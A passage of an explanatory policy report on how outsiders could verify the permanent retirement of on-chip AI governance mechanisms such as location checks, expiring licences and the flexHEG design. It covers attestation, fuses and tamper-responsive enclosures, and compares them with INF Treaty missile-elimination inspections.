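# Verifying to outsiders that an AI chip governance mechanism has been permanently retired

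## What outsiders need to know before believing a chip control is gone

A chip governance mechanism is hardware or firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip's own functions) that checks, reports or limits an AI chip's use on behalf of someone other than its owner. AI chips are the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models, and many are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Under US export controls, sellers need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship advanced AI chips to many countries. Most proposals for on-chip mechanisms were prompted by smugglers evading these controls. A few are meant for possible future treaties under which rival states would each accept limits on their own chips.

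The operator of an AI chip governance mechanism may want to retire it if a treaty lapses, an export rule changes, or engineers find that the mechanism is itself a security hole. Retiring it means ending it so that nobody can switch it on again. Chip owners and foreign governments, who never ran the mechanism, would need some way to confirm that it is gone. Inspectors have faced the same difficulty with missiles, bombers and weapons programmes, where people have argued for decades about what counts as proof.

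### How far the proposals have got

The simplest proposal is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a short message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent came from within about 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can make it look closer only by stealing the key and answering from another machine nearer the server.

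Nvidia has built a check of this sort. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) describes it as an optional software update for customers, which the company had so far shown only in private. That same month Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Customers choose whether to run it, so it is not a governance mechanism in the sense used here. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster of Illinois says Nvidia's own staff told him they could do it. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University,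 takes a middle position. It finds that a ping system backed by physical inspections is affordable and would produce leads on smugglers, but has serious weaknesses that have had too little attention.

Licences that expire go further, because they can stop a chip from working. The firmware checks for a signed licence with an end date, and once the licence lapses, it either keeps the chip from starting or slows it down. Foster earlier told Reuters of a plan to keep chips from booting without a proper export licence. He now plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Nobody has yet made such a licence a condition of running AI chips.

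Updatable usage rules are the most general of the three mechanisms. A chip might refuse to join a cluster above a certain size, and the parties who set that cap could later raise or lower it by sending a signed update. flexHEG, a design for a tamper-resistant unit that would enforce such rules on each chip, is still a proposal. Nobody has installed any of the three on AI chips at scale, so nobody has had to retire one.

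The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, might not require any mechanism on the chip itself. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Exporters might be able to satisfy it with on-site audits, legal statements or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Representative Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version for the annual defence bill that gives the Commerce Secretary a year to require one or more of these for exported AI chips. Of the options it names, only the ping-based location check would necessarily put anything on the chip. The text does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch or a location check that needs new hardware.

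Huizenga's text has no expiry date and no procedure for removing a mechanism from chips already in service. The Secretary may waive the requirements, after 30 days' notice to Congress, on finding among other things that they unduly burden American competitiveness, but a waiver lifts the legal duty without removing the code. Regulators may also demand a report whenever there is evidence of "efforts to disable" a mechanism, and the text has no separate category for authorized disabling.

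In July 2026 the Act was one of three chip bills slated for the Senate's defence bill, alongside the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills, presumably the same three. The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the full package might appear within days. If the Act becomes law this month in something like Huizenga's form, the first mechanisms are due by December 2027. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose author disclaims any legal expertise, calculates that stronger ones could take about four years. Engineers will decide how the first mechanisms work, and so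 how hard they are to retire, well before anyone asks to retire them.

### Five claims inside "permanently retired"

A vendor who announces that its location check has gone for good is making at least five claims:

1. The rules no longer run.
2. No update can bring them back.
3. The signing keys are gone.
4. The retirement covers every chip.
5. Newly made chips lack the mechanism.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. An operator can easily stop the rules from running and just as easily restart them. The operator of a location check can stop sending pings, but the chip would still answer if they resumed. An operator of expiring licences can issue a permit with no end date, but the firmware will still check for a permit. If the rules can be updated, installing an empty set has the same effect. In each case the chip behaves as if it were unrestricted, but the operator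 could restore the limits within a day.

Whoever holds the vendor's signing key can restore a retired mechanism with a routine firmware update. The key is a secret number used to produce digital signatures, and the chip accepts new firmware only if it carries a valid one. Designers can guard against this with fuses, which are bits on the chip that can be set once and never reset. Setting one might make the chip refuse to load the mechanism's code. No update can skip this check if permanent start-up code in the silicon reads the fuse, but if updatable firmware reads it, the key holder can sign a new version that ignores it. Even a well-placed fuse blocks only the code it was meant to block, and the key holder could put the same function in another part of the firmware. Location checks appeal to legislators because they need no new hardware, but this also means that a software update could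 reinstall them after they are removed.

Destroying the signing key would prevent the vendor from using it to restore the control. But vendors also use signing keys to issue security fixes, so chip owners would lose those too unless the mechanism had its own key. Outsiders also couldn't confirm by inspection that the key was gone, because a key is a number and someone could keep a copy on a scrap of paper.

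Showing that a retirement covers every chip requires a list of every chip. Huizenga's text would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and current user of each exported chip. Rehman objects that this record is optional, and thinks it could help verify a later treaty. The record would omit chips that never left the United States. CSET considers the smuggling of chips to China and elsewhere beyond dispute but the number unknown, so any list would have a gap of unknown size. Even if a vendor removed the mechanism from every chip in service, it could build it into next year's model.

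### Who needs convincing, and of what

A company that owns ten thousand chips, or the state that imported them, fears that some control secretly remains. This fear has some basis, since American authorities have hidden location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. The trackers were separate from the chips' workings, and investigators used them only on suspect shipments, but an importer who has read about them is unlikely to trust a vendor's assurance. Nvidia has been in dispute with China over the same suspicion and denies that its chips contain any hidden control.

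The owner has the chips, so it can test them, monitor their network traffic or keep them offline. It does not need to care whether the mechanism was retired on other people's chips. An importing state has more to worry about, because it will also want to buy the next generation of chips.

A rival state is in a different position from a chip owner. Suppose two governments have each capped the size of their AI training runs, using mechanisms on the chips to enforce the caps, and have agreed to lift them on the same day. Each may fear that the other dropped its limits early and is already training without them. To rule that out, the rival needs proof that the mechanism was still running the day before the agreed date, which proof of retirement doesn't provide. Each may also fear that the other has kept a switch, for instance over chips it once exported, and could use it in a crisis. A fuse reading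 may satisfy an owner about the chips in its own building, but it gives the rival no information about a data centre the rival cannot enter. The list of chips is therefore the hardest part of the rival's problem.

### What a chip's own report is worth

The usual evidence of what a chip is running is attestation, a report signed by the chip itself. When the chip starts, a small protected part called the root of trust computes a fingerprint of the firmware about to load. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if any bit of the firmware changes. The chip puts it in a report, along with settings such as the state of the chip's fuses, and signs the report with a key stored inside the chip. An outsider checks the signature against a certificate from the vendor, then compares the fingerprint with those of known firmware versions. If both match, the outsider has good grounds to think that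 a genuine chip is running that version. This assumes that the root of trust reports accurately and that nobody else has the key.

Remote attestation, in which a chip reports a signed fingerprint of its firmware, assumes that the chip's vendor is trustworthy. That is reasonable for a bank that rents chips from a cloud company and wants to know whether the cloud company has tampered with anything. But an owner who fears a hidden control fears the vendor, or the government behind it, and the vendor designed the root of trust and issued the certificates. The evidence comes from the suspect chip itself, so anyone able to secretly keep the mechanism working could probably also make the chip report that it was gone. Even a matching fingerprint shows only which firmware is running, so someone independent would still have to read that firmware and check that the mechanism isn't in it.

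The strength of a piece of evidence can be measured by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the retirement is real divided by the probability of seeing it if the retirement is fake. The outsider multiplies their prior odds by this ratio. If a real retirement always yields a "retired" report and a faker could produce the same report 90% of the time, the ratio is 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1, and an outsider who starts at 50% belief rises to only about 53%. If a faker could produce it 1% of the time, the ratio is 100 and belief rises to about 99%. A suspicious government that starts at 10% would end at about 11% in the first case and about 92% in the second.

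Ten thousand chips that all report retirement under one vendor's certificates are little better evidence than one chip, since whoever can fake one report can fake them all. Two checks that fail for unrelated reasons give much stronger evidence. If a genuine retirement always passes and a faker could beat each check 10% of the time, each check has a likelihood ratio of 10, and passing both gives a ratio of 100. If one stolen key beats both checks, the ratio stays at 10, and an outsider who began at even odds reaches only about 91% confidence that the control is gone.

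Nobody can look these percentages up for a real chip, so outsiders have to estimate them by judging how a fake would work. Past cases help because they show what people could and could not fake when the stakes were high. The useful questions about each case are what outsiders witnessed, what they could not see, and how hard the step would be to reverse. The first two answers determine how easily a faker could have produced the same evidence, and the third determines how long outsiders can rely on their conclusion. For example, if a vendor deletes its location check by software update, outsiders see a new firmware version and a changed fingerprint. They do not see the signing keys, the chips in other people's buildings, or whatever else the silicon can do. The vendor could reverse the deletion with one more signed update.

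## What a chip can report about its own retirement: the flexHEG proposal

The fullest published design for a chip governance mechanism is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). David Dalrymple, a researcher at the British government's research agency ARIA, came up with the concept, and ARIA commissioned three reports on it, published in April 2025. In 2024 its designers were building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, without trying to meet all of their own security requirements. They gave more thought than most to protecting owners from hidden controls, so their design is a fair test of how much a chip's own reports can prove.

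### How flexHEG would work

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding two parts to each AI chip. One is the Guarantee Processor, a small general-purpose computer that sits between the chip and everything outside it. It can read the data and instructions that pass in and out, so it can, for example, count the computation used to train a model. It can also sign statements about what it has counted and block work that breaks any rules in its firmware.

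The other part is the Secure Enclosure, a casing around the chip, its memory and the Guarantee Processor. If sensors in the casing detect an attempt to open it, the enclosure wipes the secrets inside, including the private key that signs the chip's statements. Designers can also set it to permanently disable the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes tamper-evident from tamper-responsive enclosures. A tamper-evident enclosure only shows afterwards that somebody opened it, which is enough when inspectors can visit and want to check past use. A tamper-responsive enclosure disables the chip as soon as it detects tampering. Mechanisms that restrict the owner's future behaviour need the tamper-responsive kind, since an owner could otherwise remove the Guarantee Processor and keep using the chip.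 Petrie and Aarne think nation states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find it hard to estimate the cost per chip.

New rules arrive as signed firmware updates. The Guarantee Processor computes the update's fingerprint, checks each signature against a list of authorised parties, counts each party once, and installs the update only if enough of them have signed. With five states on the list and a threshold of four, any two states can block an update by refusing to sign. An update can also change the threshold or the list.

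Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sketch a version in which every approver must sign a rule change and each update expires after, say, three months. A chip whose update has expired locks down or falls back to a restrictive minimum set of rules. If the members walked away from the scheme, their chips would stop working properly within a few months. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the current version when the approvers cannot agree on a new one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey, lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory among the open questions for chips that depend on renewable licences, and finds that nobody has yet built a prototype of such a chip. Under either design, the parties would have to deliberately sign off on retiring the mechanism.

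### What the designers promise owners

In the February 2025 talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) proposed hardware that both a chip's owner and a governing authority could trust. The owner should be able to rely on it never to leak or alter the owner's data, whatever firmware is installed later, and the authority should be able to rely on it to refuse forbidden computations, whatever the owner tries. The authority could restrict a chip only through policies it had disclosed, with no "secret lever" for shutting down an owner's work.

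This promise rests mainly on open-source design. Petrie and Aarne want the Guarantee Processor's design and code to be public. They think this is feasible because the processor can be small and simple, and publishing it would reveal none of the trade secrets of the chip beside it. Outsiders could then study the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), adds that owners could compile each update themselves from the published code, and that a chip would never "phone home" without its owner's permission.

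The designers concede that a global regime for controlling computing power could be badly abused. They would require several major states to approve every rule, write limits into national law, and keep enforcement off personal devices. They also suggest a baseline ruleset, a list of computations that no update could forbid, which they compare to a bill of rights. Aarne and Petrie warn that an approver could secretly free its own chips and then refuse to sign updates for everyone else's, so that its rivals' chips lock down. They think governments would gain no direct power to restrict anyone if the Guarantee Processor only verifies and never blocks.

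The flexHEG reports mostly treat the end of the scheme as something to prevent. A state could leave by going back to making chips without flexHEG, which would take long enough for others to react. Aarne and Petrie also discuss a "ratchet" that lets updates loosen the rules but never tighten them. None of the reports sets out a procedure for retiring the mechanism on chips already in service.

Dalrymple wanted updates that could irreversibly narrow what later updates may do, which would be a natural tool for a retirement. Two months after the talk, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judged this most likely infeasible on early versions. The chip would need a precise language for rules, definitions in that language of terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch", and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can update. A full retirement is easier because a chip that rejects every update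 needs no definition of a bad one, though it would also lose security fixes.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a flexHEG chip in a data centre enforces a cap on the size of training runs, and a verifier in another country wants to know what the chip is running. The exchange has four steps.

1. **Challenge.** The verifier sends the chip a long random number, called a nonce. Without it, the owner could replay a report that the chip signed last month. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, makes the nonce compulsory in its attestation format.
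2. **Measurement.** The chip collects its settings and the fingerprint of the Guarantee Processor's firmware, which the root of trust took at start-up and stored where the firmware could not change it.
3. **Signature.** The chip signs all of this, together with the nonce, using its device key.
4. **Certificate chain.** Checking the signature takes two certificates. One, signed at the factory, ties the device key's public half to a genuine chip, and the other, signed with the vendor's root key, covers the factory's key. The verifier obtained the root key's public half in advance.

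The verifier then looks up the fingerprint and finds that it belongs to the firmware version with the cap. The nonce, signature and certificates show that a chip certified by the vendor has just produced this report. Only the measurement is evidence of what the chip is running, and the verifier has to trust it without being able to check it. The IETF's *CCA Reference Attestation Token* (2024), a draft format for one family of secure processors, defines the root of trust as the minimum that everyone must trust implicitly, because nothing deeper in the device can check it.

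Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory could publish its own table of the chips' public keys, to reduce reliance on the vendor's certificates. Anyone could compare the tables, so a vendor could not add a chip the monitors had never seen without being detected. The tables would not increase the verifier's confidence in the measurement.

### Retiring the same chip

Suppose the approvers agree to lift the cap for good and sign a final update with no rules and no expiry date. The chip installs it and restarts, the verifier sends a fresh nonce, and the new report contains the fingerprint of the version without rules. If the root of trust works as intended, the report is accurate. But the Guarantee Processor is still in place, and the approvers could add rules again the next day.

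They could make restoring the cap harder by using the final update to change the list of approvers. If the list now required the owner's signature, nobody could restore the cap without the owner's consent, and security fixes would remain possible. A rival state could get the same protection by holding a required signature of its own. This is the closest the published design comes to a retirement, and it needs no new hardware. But it works only if the firmware enforces the list, and outsiders can learn what the firmware is only through the chip's measurement, so it doesn't help an owner who distrusts the root of trust.

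The alternative is to destroy the Guarantee Processor. In the most robust version of flexHEG, which Petrie and Aarne call the Interlock, all data and instructions must pass through a component that the Guarantee Processor controls, so destroying the processor would leave the chip useless. Building in a spare path to open at retirement would violate the original requirements, set out in the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), which allow no workable way to bypass the check without leaving the device permanently inoperable. An owner could therefore scrap a chip built to that standard but could not keep using it without the processor.

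Petrie and Aarne also describe looser versions, such as a Guarantee Processor on a card that plugs into a spare slot. If the firmware did not require the card, an engineer could remove it and the chip would keep working. But the chip could then no longer answer the verifier's challenges, and a chip that does not answer could be retired, broken, unplugged, or running in a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state wanting to avoid attestation could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip send a regular "all OK" signal and that inspectors investigate any chip that stops. Under that rule, a properly retired chip would look the same as one that had been tampered with.

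A real retirement of this kind always produces silence, but someone faking retirement can also produce silence every time. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore 1, so it gives the outsider no reason to change their belief. In flexHEG as published, a processor that can still report can also still enforce, and once it can do neither, the outsider has no report to check.

### Four ways round the problem

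The simplest idea is for the Guarantee Processor to sign a final statement and then erase its device key. The verifier could first check, by an ordinary attestation, that the chip was running a short public program that only signs, erases the key and halts. But the chip has to sign before it erases the key, so the statement describes something that has not happened yet, and the verifier cannot get another one afterwards. A later signature from the supposedly erased key would expose a fraud, but a cheat could avoid this by never using the key where outsiders might see.

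Erasing the device key may also leave the governance mechanism working. The chip uses that key to sign reports, but it needs only the approvers' public keys to accept a new rule, so it could still obey updates after the erasure. Erasure works better for retiring a location check, because a chip without its key cannot sign a reply to a ping. In either case, the outsider must trust the chip's root of trust until the key is erased, and must trust the factory not to have kept a copy.

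Engineers could instead separate reporting from enforcement by giving reporting to a separate, smaller root of trust with no wiring that would let it block anything. After the approvers had shut down the Guarantee Processor, this reporter would stay on and answer every new challenge. Petrie and colleagues name two open-source security designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as starting points for the Guarantee Processor, and either might serve for the reporter. The outsider would have to trust the chip's designer that the reporter has no way to interfere and that it monitors every part of the chip where an enforcing function could sit. The first claim is much easier to audit because it concerns one small circuit, while the second concerns the whole chip.

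A separate reporter would not help retire a location check. Petrie and colleagues point out that location verification requires only a device that can reliably prove its identity, which the reporter does. An owner who wanted to avoid location checks would have to keep the reporter offline, and then it could not report the retirement.

Aarne and Petrie propose that parties who distrust the designer help with the design. They recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and argue that reviewers may not spot a subtle weakness in a finished design. Rival blocs could design the parts together and make each other justify every choice. If that failed, each bloc could supply its own Guarantee Processor and its own enclosure. The device would lock down if the two processors gave different outputs, and one enclosure would be nested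 inside the other. At retirement both processors would report, and each bloc could rely on the one it had built. Countries outside the blocs would have to trust only that the two were not colluding.

Aarne and Petrie think this duplication would be affordable even if it raised the cost of the security parts from about 5% to 10%. A more serious drawback is that if a processor can lock the device by disagreeing, its maker can stop the device. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one compromised processor could be enough for sabotage. The blocs would also need to cooperate before anyone made the chips, and each would have to trust that the factory had built the agreed design. If Congress requires location checks by December 2027, Nvidia will probably have designed the chips that carry them without help from the Chinese engineers who doubt the company.

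The last option is a fuse that outsiders can read. Setting it would permanently disable the Guarantee Processor, and an inspector could read it with their own meter through two metal contacts on the outside of the package. The reading would not depend on firmware, a key or a certificate, and it would work with the chip switched off. The inspector would learn that the fuse was set, but would have to trust the designer and the factory that the contacts led to that fuse, that the fuse controlled the Guarantee Processor, and that the chip had no second enforcement mechanism. Checking these points would require examining the silicon. Inspectors would also have to test every chip in person. At two minutes each, ten thousand chips would take one person about 42 working days.

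FlexHEG already relies on parts of this kind. Petrie and Aarne suggest scattering thousands or millions of antifuses, which start disconnected and join permanently under high voltage, so that tampering can permanently disable the chip. A retirement fuse would instead release the chip from the rules, so anyone who blew it early would escape them. The chip would therefore have to prevent the fuse from being blown without the approvers' signatures.

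The fuse and the jointly built design complement each other best. With a readable fuse, outsiders don't need a still-active component to report the retirement, and with a joint design they don't need to trust a single company about what the fuse does. Outsiders would still have to check the factory, and rival governments would have to plan for the mechanism's retirement before the first chip is made.

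### What current standards let a chip claim

Standard formats for attestation reports already exist, and two of them have fields that come close to describing a retirement. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines a signed set of claims about the state of a device, such as a phone or a piece of network equipment, which the recipient uses to decide how far to trust the device. It was published in 2025 as RFC 9711, a standard from the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

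One of the claims covers the device's debug facilities, the special access that lets engineers look inside a running chip and alter what it does. The IETF standard lists five possible states: Enabled, Disabled, Disabled Since Boot, Disabled Permanently, and Disabled Fully and Permanently. "Disabled Permanently" presumably leaves some access that somebody could reopen, since the standard also has a fuller state, and an outsider should ask who could do so. A claim that a governance mechanism was "permanently retired" would likewise need to distinguish a control that the owner cannot switch back on from one that nobody can, including the vendor.

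Debug status matters to a retirement because open debug access might let somebody put the mechanism back. The Open Compute Project's format requires a debug-status claim, so data-centre chips that follow it will report this anyway. The format also allows private claims, and a vendor could use one to declare a mechanism retired. Outsiders would then depend on the vendor to explain what the claim meant.

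*Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token* (Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, 2025) describes the report produced by devices that follow the security specifications of Arm, the British chip designer. Published as RFC 9783, it is an informational independent submission, so it lacks the consensus behind RFC 9711. It includes a lifecycle state named "decommissioned", but this does not describe a chip whose owner wants to remove only the governance function and keep training models on it. The state also has the same problem as flexHEG. Somebody has to sign the report that a device's security functions are out of service, and if the device itself can still sign, some of those functions are still working.

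### An enclosure that keeps inspectors out

An outsider who doesn't accept any of these reports may want to open the chip and inspect it. A tamper-responsive enclosure would react as it would to any intrusion, by wiping the keys and perhaps ruining the chip. If it did this by blowing fuses, and the retirement was also recorded in fuses, the inspector might no longer be able to tell which fuses had been blown before the inspection.

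The enclosure could also stay active after the mechanism it protects is retired. Petrie and colleagues keep its sensors and self-destruct separate from the Guarantee Processor so that nobody can set them off remotely. This protects owners, but an update that removes all the rules would leave the enclosure armed, possibly with a battery that keeps the sensors running when the power is off. A "retired" chip might still destroy itself when a technician opened the enclosure. A complete retirement would need an authorised way to disarm the enclosure, and the approvers would want to be sure that nobody could use it before retirement.

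Inspectors could avoid part of this conflict by taking their samples at the factory, before the enclosure goes on, but those samples would not reveal later changes. They could also agree with the owner to use tamper-evident enclosures, which do not self-destruct and can be opened by a technician in front of both sides and then replaced. Petrie and Aarne consider these sufficient for mechanisms that only verify how a chip has been used. Mechanisms that enforce rules need self-destructing enclosures, so the controls that owners would most want removed are also the hardest to inspect.

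## Missiles destroyed in front of inspectors: the INF Treaty

A missile is much easier to inspect than a sealed chip. Its owner can bring it into the open, let foreign officers measure it, and then burn it, saw it up or explode it while they watch. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having any ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Between 1988 and 1991 the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under this kind of inspection, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Arms controllers call this elimination, as opposed to conversion, which leaves a weapon in service but unable to do the forbidden task.

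### Agreeing on what existed

Before destroying anything, each side gave the other a list of every banned missile and launcher it had on 1 November 1987, with their locations and supporting equipment. Each side had to update this list within 30 days of the treaty taking effect on 1 June 1988, and every six months after that (Reagan Library, 1987). The Soviet Union declared 130 sites and the United States 31.

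Inspectors then spent 60 days checking the lists on the ground. American teams made 114 of these baseline inspections and Soviet teams made 31, and together they recorded 7,681 items, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An American team also picked one missile of each Soviet type at random and measured its length, width, height and weight. American inspectors later used these figures to recognise each type. A Soviet team did the same with the American missiles.

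General Roland Lajoie, the first head of the American inspection agency, recalled in *The INF Treaty* that Soviet officials said they never took the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, out of its launch canister because it became too unstable. They eventually relented, removed the missile, separated its two stages, and let the Americans weigh and measure each stage with American instruments.

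### One Pershing II and one SS-20

Both governments had agreed on a procedure for each type of missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* gives the steps in full.

The Pershing II was a single-warhead nuclear missile that the US Army had based in West Germany. To destroy one, the Army first had to withdraw the whole battery it belonged to, and the United States had to tell the Soviet Union the date and place at least 30 days ahead. Up to 20 Soviet inspectors could attend, and they gave 72 hours' notice of their arrival. The Army could not begin the destruction without them, according to Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*.

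Before a missile reached the destruction site, in Texas or Colorado, the Americans could remove its nuclear warhead device and its guidance equipment. A Soviet inspector then confirmed the type and number of missiles and checked that nobody had fitted measuring instruments to the rocket stages, presumably because an instrumented burn could double as an engine test. The crew bolted each stage to a stand and lit it. An inspector had to keep the stage in sight from the check until the fuel had burned out. Workers crushed the empty casing and the missile's front section, and buried the casing on Army land. The Soviet team leader and an American representative both signed a record of what the crew had destroyed.

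Workers destroyed the launcher separately. At Hausen in West Germany, they separated its vehicle from the mechanism that raised and fired the missile, then cut each part of that mechanism into two roughly equal pieces. They also cut the vehicle's chassis in half. The protocol required them to make all these cuts "at locations that are not assembly joints".

An assembly joint is where the factory fastened two parts together. If workers had separated the launcher there, a mechanic could have refastened the parts. A cut through the middle of a beam ruins the beam, so anyone restoring the launcher must make a new beam or weld the old one and trust the weld. The protocol's stated aim was "to preclude the possibility of restoration", and the rule made repairing a destroyed launcher about as much work as building a new one. Cutting could not stop a country with a launcher factory from building another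 launcher, but the treaty separately banned that.

The Soviet Union destroyed most of its SS-20s with explosives. Lajoie led the American team that watched the first explosion, at the Kapustin Yar test range in the summer of 1988. His inspectors measured the missile in its open canister and withdrew to a safe distance. After the Soviet crew blew it up, the inspectors returned to confirm that nothing was left. The Soviet Union disposed of another 72 SS-20s by launching them, which the treaty allowed for up to 100 missiles in the first six months.

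The treaty required less destruction of the SS-20's launcher than of the Pershing's. Workers cut up the launching mechanism and the supports that kept the vehicle level, but they only had to shorten the chassis by at least 78 centimetres behind the rear axle. The Soviet Union could presumably keep using the vehicle as a heavy truck. Each side could keep 15 missiles for display after draining or removing their propellant, and the Smithsonian's air and space museum in Washington has exhibited an SS-20 beside a Pershing II.

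The Americans burned the last Pershing II stages on 6 May 1991. The Soviet crew blew up the last SS-20s six days later, and workers at Sarny, in Ukraine, finished destroying the last launchers on 28 May, just before the three-year deadline.

### The inspections and their cost

The INF Treaty provided for five kinds of inspection. By the time the Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20s, American inspectors had carried out more than 400 inspections and Soviet inspectors more than 230, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

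| Inspection | What inspectors checked | American | Soviet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The declared lists, in the first 60 days | 114 | 31 |
| Elimination | The destruction of each item | 129 teams | 64 teams |
| Closeout | That a base had stopped all banned activity | Every site declared closed | Every site declared closed |
| Short-notice | Any listed site, open or closed | 60 by mid-1991 | 60 by mid-1991 |
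| Factory gate | Missiles leaving one plant | Continuous, at Votkinsk | Continuous, at Magna, Utah |

Early in 1988, American officials estimated that the work would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year, including escorts for Soviet inspectors. At that rate, three years would have cost the United States about $360 million, or about $134,000 for each missile that either side destroyed. These were planning figures, so actual spending may have differed, and they exclude the Soviet Union's own costs.

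### What the inspectors never saw

The treaty did not restrict what the owner did with the nuclear warhead devices and guidance equipment after removing them from the missiles. The owner could store them or use them in another weapon, and inspectors had no right to follow them. The INF Treaty therefore removed a class of missiles without requiring either side to give up any nuclear explosives.

Warheads and guidance sets are small enough to hide, but they cannot reach a target without a missile. Rebuilding the missile force would have meant reopening factories, flight-testing missiles and training crews, and satellites could have detected much of that. The two governments destroyed the parts that were hardest to replace in secret, and did not have to show each other their warhead designs.

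Inspectors also couldn't search freely for missiles that were missing from the lists. Lajoie stressed that the treaty let his teams visit only declared sites. In the first three years each side had 20 short-notice inspections a year. If the Soviet Union had hidden missiles at one of its 130 declared sites, inspecting 20 sites at random would have given about a 15% chance of visiting that site in any year. Inspectors had no chance of finding a missile in an undeclared cave. Lajoie considered satellites and other national intelligence far more important than his own inspectors, because they could cover the whole country.

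Critics in Washington emphasized this gap. Reason's *Trust But Verify* suggested that the Soviet Union could be keeping SS-20s in sheds built for a longer-range missile, the SS-25. A newspaper clipping filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) cites unnamed sources who said that the defence secretary had asked the military's intelligence chief to lower his estimate of the SS-20 force, which the Soviet Union had declared to be about 650 missiles.

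The same file contains a speech by Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, who conceded that nobody could guarantee that the Soviets had no hidden missiles. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, could offer hope of such a guarantee, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on its territory. Nitze argued that hidden missiles would be of little use because the Soviets could not test them, train troops to fire them or maintain their bases without being caught. This is a good argument about a whole missile force, but it is weaker against a state that wants only a few missiles for a crisis and would accept some doubt about whether they still worked.

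### Watching the factory gate at Votkinsk

The Soviet Union had assembled its SS-20s at a plant in Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, and in 1988 the plant was still assembling SS-25s. The SS-25 was legal because it could fly about 10,500 kilometres, well beyond the treaty's upper limit. But its first stage, canister and railcar resembled the SS-20's. The treaty made an exception so that the Soviets could keep producing it. In return, the United States could station up to 30 inspectors at the plant for as long as 13 years.

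The Americans feared that an SS-20 might leave the Votkinsk plant inside an SS-25 canister. They could not enter the plant, so they had to check for substitutions at the gate. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-25 had three stages to the SS-20's two, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long, against 2.87 metres for the SS-20's. To tell the missiles apart inside closed canisters, the inspectors weighed and measured each missile railcar, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened. They also planned to X-ray every missile that left. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner at Votkinsk. At the plant in Utah that had made Pershing motors, Soviet inspectors had four cameras and measured vehicles with a striped pole.

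The X-ray machine caused the most serious quarrel. The Americans declared it ready in January 1990, but Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to how it stored images. In March they moved three missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. The inspectors looked inside one canister but could only measure the other two railcars from outside, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and the machine was in use by the end of the month. The Americans had less evidence about the two unopened canisters than the treaty entitled them to, though nothing suggests that either held an SS-20.

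The same problem arose in the field, because the Soviet Union was turning some old SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. Inspectors there used neutron detectors. The SS-25 carried one warhead and the SS-20 three, so the neutrons coming through their canisters formed different patterns. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how a team first took reference readings at one base of each type. If a later reading differed from the reference by more than 50%, the Soviets had to open the canister. Even if all the readings matched, the inspectors could have one canister of their choice opened at random.

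### Why a ban is easier to check than a limit

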